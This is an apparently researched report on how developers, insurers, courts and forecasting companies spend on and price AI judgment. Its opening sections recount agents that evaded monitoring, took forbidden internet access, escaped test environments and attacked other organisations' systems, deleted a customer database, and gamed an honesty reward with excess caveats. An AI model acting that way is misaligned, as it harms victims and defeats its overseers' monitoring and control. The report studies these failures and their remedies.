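In early April, Anthropic began redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. It did this because its use of agents was growing and it expected well-resourced attackers to target its new model. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before the July disclosures. The accidents therefore can't explain the decision, which shows that a developer may also spend heavily to prepare for dangers it expects.

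After the disclosures, Anthropic suspended external security tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks, with rewards, on which a model practises. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until a person could review them.

The episode also showed that developers often wait for an accident before they spend. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents leave messages for one another and get forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The reported reorganisation of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, is harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the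 team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

### Confining an agent or improving it

Neither company has given separate totals for its spending on confining its models and on improving their judgment, but their descriptions of the work allow a rough division.

| Developer | Containment and monitoring | Judgment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated test environments; less internet access; monitors that read a model's reasoning; alerts that page staff | Rewards for spotting broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within permissions |
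| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks escape attempts; stronger isolation; rules for outside evaluators | Removing training tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training; tests with no permitted solution |

Containment appeals to developers because it works quickly and they can check the results. OpenAI estimated that if its existing monitors had been running on these tests, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had built these protections for its customers but left them off in its own tests. A developer that can get such a reduction from software it already owns has less reason to retrain the model.

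Monitoring can fail too, so it is useful to have a model that won't attack anyone even when it does. In a pilot review, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

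Better judgment is also a better purchase for customers than isolation. A customer's agent needs access to real files and accounts to do its job, so it can't be sealed off the way a test agent can. Blocking the internet in OpenAI's laboratory would not have helped PocketOS. A model that had learned to stop when a task was broken, or to ask before exceeding its permissions, might have left the database alone.

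OpenAI's new rewards address the same fault that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks. OpenAI now grades how a model finished a task as well as whether it did, and gives credit for recognising that a task is impossible. The company says it was already working on alignment training and that the incident sharpened its focus. The incident seems to have led OpenAI to reward restraint directly, though it hasn't published results showing how much restraint this produced.

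Rewarding good judgment can be difficult. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, partly because the model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. More of this training would have made the model sound careful without necessarily making it more accurate. Anthropic changed the training environments before resuming training.

Two months later it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. To test whether such faults matter, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated security tests, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved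 less.

The experiment supports spending on cleaner training tasks, which should improve an agent's judgment wherever it is used. The experiment was an extreme case, because a normal training run would mix bad environments with many good ones. Anthropic also says that cheating during training isn't the only cause of such behaviour. Fixing the tasks also makes models more skilled, because a model learns little about programming from a test it can pass by cheating. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to pay for at least part of this work.

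Much of the later spending has gone to security. Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, reported that OpenAI had put a quarter of its developers on security fixes in one sprint and was raising the rewards it pays outsiders for finding flaws. In November OpenAI announced another sprint, where researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. This work protects OpenAI from attackers as well as from its own agents, so the spending is a poor measure of demand for judgment.

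### Why a developer may not want to pause alone

A developer that pauses can lose customers to competitors. Suppose a pause saves a developer $300 million in expected accident costs. It also costs the developer $200 million in delayed sales if every developer pauses, or $500 million in delayed and lost sales if it pauses alone. Each developer is then $100 million better off if they all pause, but $200 million worse off if it is the only one. A developer will therefore carry on unless it trusts its rivals to pause too.

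Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it adopted a policy that no longer requires this when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others.

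Anthropic had already distinguished two kinds of pacing in August. A company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, as Anthropic did when it closed training environments. But slowing the whole field requires governments and companies to reach an agreement they can verify. Anthropic supports such an agreement, and although it would also keep Anthropic from losing customers to a less careful rival, that commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

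Competition doesn't rule out every pause. Since July, OpenAI has twice stopped some of its training without waiting for its rivals, though the second pause ended after 11 days. The main AI companies have since signed a White House agreement on responsible development, but it isn't binding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A developer therefore can't rely on it to make a rival stop too.

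### How an insurer could price judgment

An insurer could reward a careful developer even if its rivals aren't careful. It would first have to estimate how often an agent causes a loss and how large the loss is, which is the work of underwriting. If a firm runs *N* jobs a year, a fraction *q* of them cause a loss, and the average loss is *L*, the insurer can charge

premium = (1 + *k*)*NqL*,

where *k* covers its expenses and profit. Take the two agents from the earlier example, which make a destructive error in 1 job out of 1,000 and 1 out of 2,000. If a firm runs 10,000 jobs a year, each error costs $20,000 and *k* is 25 percent, the premium is $250,000 with the worse agent and $125,000 with the better one. The firm would pay up to $125,000 a year more for the better agent, even if it couldn't see any difference itself.

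The insurer needs an audit to learn which agent is which. In 50,000 trial jobs, the worse agent would make about 50 errors on average and the better one about 25, so the test would rarely confuse the two. At $1 a job, the test costs $50,000. That may be too much for one customer, but the insurer can use the results for every customer with the same agent.

The method is most likely to fail when trial jobs don't resemble real ones. Anthropic's case shows that a model may behave recklessly because it thinks it is in a simulation, while another might behave well in an audit because it suspects a test. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult. A developer may also change its model a month after the audit.

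The insurer then decides which losses to leave out. It might make the firm pay the first $5,000 of each loss, so that the firm still has a reason to supervise its agent. It will also cap what it pays, and it may exclude AI losses altogether if it can't estimate them. Under a complete exclusion, a firm whose agent has good judgment gets no discount over a firm whose agent is reckless. But each firm bears its own losses, which encourages care if it has enough assets to pay.

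AI losses are also hard to insure because many can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than about $20 million. But if all the firms use the same model, and the risk is a 1 percent chance of a bad update that makes every agent fail, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. Its expected cost is the same, but it needs far more money in reserve.

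### What cover businesses can buy

Older policies often covered AI accidents because no clause excluded them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability policies and excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt the forms, according to The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

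It is unclear how far these exclusions have spread. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. A month later, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found a divided market with no clear standard. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The reports are compatible, because an insurer can file an exclusion form with regulators long before adding it to most of its policies.

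A court may also refuse to enforce an AI exclusion. Some exclusions define AI so broadly that they could apply to predictive text or to medical software that hospitals have used for years. A policyholder could argue that such a clause is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer. Until courts settle these disputes, a hospital may not know whether its policy covers a wrong diagnosis that began with a note an AI system made up.

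The victim of an attack may be better protected than the company whose agent carried it out. The law firm Stewarts explains why in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is responsible, and few insurers have adopted exclusions that would change this. The agent's operator may have to rely on its professional liability policy, which generally covers only an alleged wrongful act by the operator. If the victim's insurer pays and can't recover the money from the developer, the loss stays with people who had no control over the agent.

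A few insurers sell policies for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they sell such a policy. Such tests could make premiums depend on the model's judgment, but only if insurers measured destructive actions as well as wrong answers.

The available insurance limits are far too small for the largest developers. Insurers that specialise in AI, which benefit from demand for cover, put those developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5 percent of a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses.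 This would protect victims, but it would also give developers less reason to be careful unless the government charged reckless ones more.

Insurers are closer to serving small firms. From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a separate AI policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. The policy will cover some losses caused when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Both are failures of judgment. If Cowbell charges less for agents that rarely exceed their authority, a firm like PocketOS will be able to compare agents by what they cost to insure.

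The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, is trying to standardise the audit with AIUC-1, a standard for agents that covers areas including security, safety and reliability. Companies can seek certification under it, which helps buyers who can't test an agent on 50,000 jobs. But a certificate shows only that the agent passed, so a developer gains nothing by improving it beyond the threshold unless the insurer also sees the score.

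Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had no AI-specific policy and that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, so she benefits from concern about gaps in coverage. Still, low uptake seriously limits insurers' influence, because a discount for better judgment can't affect a firm that has no policy.

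### What courts and legislatures add

Developers without insurance can still be held liable. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state says the company failed to protect the public and misled people about how unsafe its products were. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

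California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. At its reported third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in a little over five minutes. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state has also asked for an injunction, which could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if it restricted how the company tests its models.

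Private parties have also sued. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, described a September suit whose central claim is that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. If courts accept the claim, a developer can't avoid liability by pointing out that no employee ordered an attack.

Florida filed its suit over ChatGPT on 1 June, before the July attack. PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit claims negligence and strict liability and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The strict liability claim matters most for AI judgment, because a court that accepted it wouldn't have to decide how careful an AI model ought to be. Section 230, a 1996 law, has often protected US web companies from liability for what users post. Moody's expects it to be less useful to AI companies, since their models help create the content.

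The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume this in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

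The directive covers death and injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for professional purposes. It doesn't compensate companies. A European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of an outage, and one in Hugging Face's position could not use it against OpenAI. A driver who lost a day at the rental counter, without injury or property damage, would have no claim under it. The directive would probably not cover a model that a developer had tested only in America and never released. Victims in all these cases would have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law.

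Illinois's audit law applies before an accident, and an audit doesn't compensate anyone, so victims still need a court or an insurer. The law's effect on agents' judgment depends on what the auditors examine. If they only confirm that a developer followed its written procedures, the developer will spend money on procedures. If they test its agents on thousands of trial jobs and record how often the agents exceed their permissions, an insurer could use the results to set a premium, and a court could use them to decide whether the developer had taken due care.

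## The market for forecasts, where judgment itself is the product

Forecasting companies are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether anyone will pay for good prediction by itself, because their customers buy a probability and can check it once the outcome is known. People who buy a coding agent, by contrast, pay for finished work and get some judgment along with it. Forecasting companies still sell only part of judgment, since a forecaster doesn't have to act on its own predictions.

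### Who buys forecasts

Trading firms have been the quickest customers. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, said that hedge funds move fast when they think they can make money from something. They can make money from a good forecast in a prediction market, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a chance of roughly 30 percent. If the true chance is 40 percent, a trader who buys 10,000 contracts at that price pays $3,000 and collects $4,000 on average.

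CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that early in a 2026 forecasting tournament, Mantic, a London start-up, gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40 percent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was roughly 30 percent. He won, though a single election can't show which estimate was better.

A company with a decision to make may gain nothing from the same improvement. Suppose it can prepare for a new regulation for $1 million, and being caught unprepared would cost it $4 million. It should prepare if the chance of the regulation is above 25 percent. If it already puts the chance at 30 percent, learning that the chance is really 40 percent is worth nothing, because it would prepare either way. Learning that the chance is 20 percent would save it $200,000 on average, because it would skip the $1 million preparation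 and face an expected loss of $800,000.

Corporate clients need answers to their own questions, which public markets rarely cover. Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government. One of Mantic's investors told CNA that some companies and government agencies had already integrated Mantic's system. Mantic declined to name its customers, so outsiders can't tell how much any of them pay.

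Some forecasting companies also bet on their own predictions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch had gained 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market. Preseen's other co-founder, Theo Summer, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million there in seven months. He doesn't expect to repeat it because, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, his AI had already made the easy profits and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

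Trading profits are an imperfect measure of what good judgment is worth to society. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that a trader can profit at other traders' expense by learning something slightly before everyone else, even if nobody makes a better decision as a result. A market can therefore overpay for this kind of foresight and underpay for foresight that prevents accidents.

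### The companies

Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mantic with Ben Day in 2024. The company adapts other laboratories' models to forecasting. It raised $4 million in a first round whose backers included the venture arm of the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). It raised another $25 million in September 2026. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported in April that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. Sooth Labs plans to help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events.

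The three rounds total about $79 million, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what customers will pay.

FutureSearch lets anyone buy a single forecast for a few dollars and get it within about ten minutes. A forecast from human superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. In 2025, researchers at Lightning Rod Labs trained a model on questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, using the real outcomes as the reward, so no person had to grade the answers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) counts this among the methods that narrowed but did not close the gap between models and superforecasters.

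A forecasting company may find it hard to keep a lead. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The start-ups can try to protect themselves with data that others lack. Mantic uses datasets behind paywalls, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits' records to decide which pundits its system should rely on. But if a general model will match a paid forecaster within six months, customers won't pay much extra for long.

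### How an AI forecaster works

A forecaster needs a question whose answer someone can check. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed. For his trial of FutureSearch, he narrowed this to how likely the rate of colds in the United States is to halve by 2040.

A program built around the language model then gathers evidence. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. Cassi AI's system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, and filters it for relevance and date, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs much simpler bots for comparison. They give a model a news summary and, before it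 states a probability, make it write down the time remaining, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer.

Most systems produce several estimates and combine them. Metaculus's simple bots run the same instructions five times, while Cassi uses several models. Suppose three runs give 50, 70 and 90 percent, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, but the average forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. The Brier score is a squared error, so the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. Runs of the same model also tend to share mistakes, so five runs help less than five independent forecasters would.

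In Cassi's system, another model reads the arguments behind the estimates and produces the final forecast. Developers can also correct the result with a formula such as

*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

If *a* is above 1, the formula moves forecasts away from 50 percent, which helps when a system is too cautious. With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent. If the system is overconfident, the developer can set *a* below 1 to move forecasts toward 50 percent. With *a* = 0.7, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 64 percent. The developer chooses the value that would have scored best on questions with known answers. People who build these bots disagree about whether such corrections help.

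FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost Alexander $8, and put the chance of halving colds at 7 percent. Its main reason was that several unlikely developments would all have to happen, including treatments for more than 200 viruses and their widespread use for a mild illness. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can score them until 2040.

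### Results against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half comes from "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction platforms.

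In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, had a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 percent of the time. The *p*-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

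*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, had already claimed parity on ForecastBench the previous November. Its researchers also tested the system on 1,610 prediction-market questions. The system was less accurate than the market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. A trading firm can profit from that even if its AI is less accurate than the market.

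Metaculus holds a separate contest in which a team of the ten best bots faces ten of its professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Zero means they did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons.

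| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1 percent, too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08, evidently because the weaker forecasters did more harm than the added numbers could offset.

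Progress came sooner than some forecasters expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027. In July, its users gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. On 5 September, Liang's bot won it, with Mantic second and FutureSearch fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions, but the result is consistent with the others. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, so he isn't a neutral judge.

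### Old baselines, borrowed prices and leaked answers

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The institute estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions, and admits that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters being better, but this criticism is fair. Its claim that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" doesn't fit the spring and summer results.

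Good Judgment also points out that models can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows models the current price on some market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. These prices already reflect much of what other people know, so Lightning Rod's claim that forecasters on ForecastBench have nothing to look up is true only of the answers.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, checked whether anyone had improved on those prices. By 11 August, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after he corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so human forecasters fell short as well as AI. The result weakens parity with the market as a selling point, because a customer with an original question has no market price to copy.

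Good Judgment reports a similar result from a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but the gain from one such success is small, because a 92 percent forecast of an event that happens has a Brier penalty of only 0.0064.

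Leaked answers are a bigger problem for the past-casting tests that companies run privately. A developer can rerun its system on old questions as often as it likes and keep the changes that raise the score. But the outcome may be in the model's training data, or the search tool may return an article published after the date of the question. Instructing the model to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research in which models given that instruction still behaved differently from models that lacked the knowledge. Live contests avoid the problem, so the Metaculus results deserve more trust than a start-up's own historical tests.

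Live contests favour short horizons. The Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly short-term ones. A forecaster at Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but that good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

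Scoring long-term questions early can also reward the wrong forecaster. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 events will happen within five years, and 20 events do. After one year, the only settled questions are those where the event has already happened. A forecaster who said 20 percent every time has a Brier score of 0.64 on them, and one who said 90 percent has a score of 0.01. After five years, the first forecaster's score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.65. Organisers can avoid this by scoring all questions with the same deadline together, but then they have to wait until that deadline.

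### Which questions attract money

Sports accounted for roughly 90 percent of trading on Kalshi during the American football season in late 2025. The rest covered elections, interest rates, asset prices, weather and all other topics, so policy and catastrophic risk together attracted less than a tenth. Exchanges earn fees on trading, and many people enjoy betting on a match that ends the same day. US law also lets the derivatives regulator block contracts on war, terrorism and assassination.

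Even without legal limits, a market would price rare disasters badly. Let *p* be the true chance of a disaster within a year, *q* the price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens, and *r* the interest rate on safe savings. A trader who thinks the price is too high can bet against the disaster for 1 − *q* and collect 1 − *p* on average. This beats a savings account only if

*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*).

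If the true chance is 1 percent and interest is 4 percent, the right-hand side is 4.8 percent, so the price could stay at 4 percent, four times the true chance, without anyone having a financial reason to correct it. An exchange can reduce this distortion by paying interest on money tied up in bets, as Kalshi has done. Markets on a large enough catastrophe have another problem, which is that no one would survive to collect the winnings.

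Long waits have a similar effect. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract with a 60 percent chance of paying $1 earns 20 percent on average. That is an excellent return if the contract settles in a week, but it comes to 0.9 percent a year if it takes twenty years.

Governments choosing between policies often need conditional forecasts, which are estimates of what will happen if some other event occurs first. An exchange has to refund the bets if the condition isn't met. If a policy has a 5 percent chance of passing, a trader who could make $1,000 from a better estimate of its effects can expect only $50, which won't pay for much research.

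A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a bad economy that helps the Democrats win an election and continues afterward. Suppose a recession has a 50 percent chance, the Democrats win 80 percent of the time in a recession and 40 percent otherwise, and neither party has any effect on the economy. The chance of a recession is then 67 percent if the Democrats win and 25 percent if they lose. A voter might wrongly conclude that the Democrats cause recessions.

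AI forecasters remove some of these obstacles because they answer conditional and long-range questions for the same few dollars as any other question. They can also consider many combinations of circumstances, which might help separate causes from coincidences. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander's article, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement.

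The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times to see what difference the change made. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment could show how much less accurate a model is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record. Superforecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated it, and their errors may be related, so many wrong forecasts could stem from one mistake. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving suggested a partial remedy for forecasting catastrophic risks in general, which is to forecast warning signs and intermediate steps that resolve sooner. This gives forecasters feedback, but someone still has to judge how closely those steps are tied to the catastrophe.

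For these neglected questions, testing may now be scarcer than forecasting. A hedge fund will pay to find out whether an AI can predict interest rates, because it can trade on the result, but nobody earns much by finding out whether the same AI can predict what a biosecurity law would do.

### From Ought to Elicit

A tool can start with charitable funding and later rely on paying customers, but it may change in the process. Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory funded partly by Coefficient Giving, studied how to delegate difficult thinking to machines while keeping the work open to inspection. In some of its experiments, each person worked on a small piece of a hard problem without seeing the whole.

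In 2020 Ought offered Elicit as a tool for forecasters. Users could express their beliefs, such as when advanced AI would arrive, as a probability curve and compare it with other people's. As language models improved, Ought rebuilt Elicit as a research assistant that finds academic papers, summarises them and puts their findings into a table. Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation in September 2023 with $9 million from investors, and raised another $22 million in 2025. It sells subscriptions to researchers and companies, and has added tools for systematic reviews, in which researchers screen hundreds or thousands of papers by fixed rules.

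Elicit shows that people will pay for help with reasoning when it replaces hours of tedious work. A pharmaceutical company already pays employees to screen papers, so it can compare the subscription with their wages. It has no such budget for drawing probability curves, and the forecasting tool Elicit began with isn't what customers now pay for. Accuracy still matters to these customers, since a review that misses an important trial can lead them to a bad decision. Elicit therefore links its claims to passages in the papers so that users can check them. Elicit has also relied on investors, so its growth doesn't show that revenue alone could support it.

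### Whether a good forecaster makes a careful agent

Forecasting benchmarks haven't shown that skill at predicting public events makes an agent more careful in its own actions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments score probabilities and give bots no opportunity to delete files or exceed their permissions. The closest evidence comes from agents that had to bet on their forecasts.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four leading models on forecasting all 104 matches of the tournament. For each match, a model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, placed a virtual $100 bet, and later reflected on the result. The researchers report that models can differ in decision quality and self-knowledge even when their predictions do not differ.

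Stair AI (2026), which sells software for auditing agents, recorded the reasoning of 56 agents that bet on the same tournament through Polymarket. 24 percent of the bets went against the outcome that the agent's own reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sensible. If an agent gives the favourite a 45 percent chance at a price of 50 cents and the underdog a 30 percent chance at 22 cents, it should bet on the underdog. The agents' bet sizes are harder to excuse. With the same forecasts and the same money, 68 percent of the agents would have finished richer if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities.

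A betting agent is supposed to take risks, and it can lose only its stake. Deleting a live database is different, so these results are only suggestive about coding agents. They do show that an agent can have a usable forecast and act badly on it, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

A developer could test the connection by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises forecasting. Both would then do thousands of trial jobs in which a few of the storage volumes were live. The developer would count how often each copy deleted a live volume and how often it interrupted someone needlessly. If the forecasting copy deleted fewer live volumes without many more needless interruptions, a grant for forecasting might also make agents safer. Mantic's customers have little reason to pay for this experiment, because they buy probabilities and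 make the decisions themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason, and they already have the agents and the computing power.

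## What government and philanthropic programmes spent and produced

Governments and charities were funding better forecasts more than a decade before start-ups could sell AI forecasts. Most of their money went to improving human predictions. AI tools came later, and very little of the money clearly went to judgment in AI models.

### American intelligence research

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It paid five university-led teams to gather forecasts from volunteers on questions such as whether a leader would lose power by a given date. IARPA compared each team's combined forecast with the simple average of a control group's forecasts.

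The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two years. The project picked out the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and had them work together. It also tested training, and *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without training would have scored between 0.178 and 0.188 with it.

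The project also moved its combined forecasts away from 50 percent, as some developers of AI forecasters do now. Suppose two people both give an event a 50 percent chance, and then each learns a different fact that raises their estimate to 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who knew both facts would put the odds at (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a chance of 84 percent. The adjustment makes up for some of the information lost in averaging. It would be a mistake if both people had learned the same fact.

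In 2017 IARPA began the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and computer models forecast better together. One entry, SAGE, showed its users forecasts from statistical models and then combined the users' forecasts with the models'. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,085 users who worked on 398 questions over eight months. The combined system was more accurate than a comparison group of people with no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data.

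IARPA's later REASON programme, which began recruiting research teams in 2023, deals with arguments instead of probabilities. It funds software that reads an intelligence analyst's draft and suggests missed evidence or points out weak reasoning. The analyst decides what to change. The software is harder to test than forecasting because researchers need expert readers to judge whether a report's reasoning has improved.

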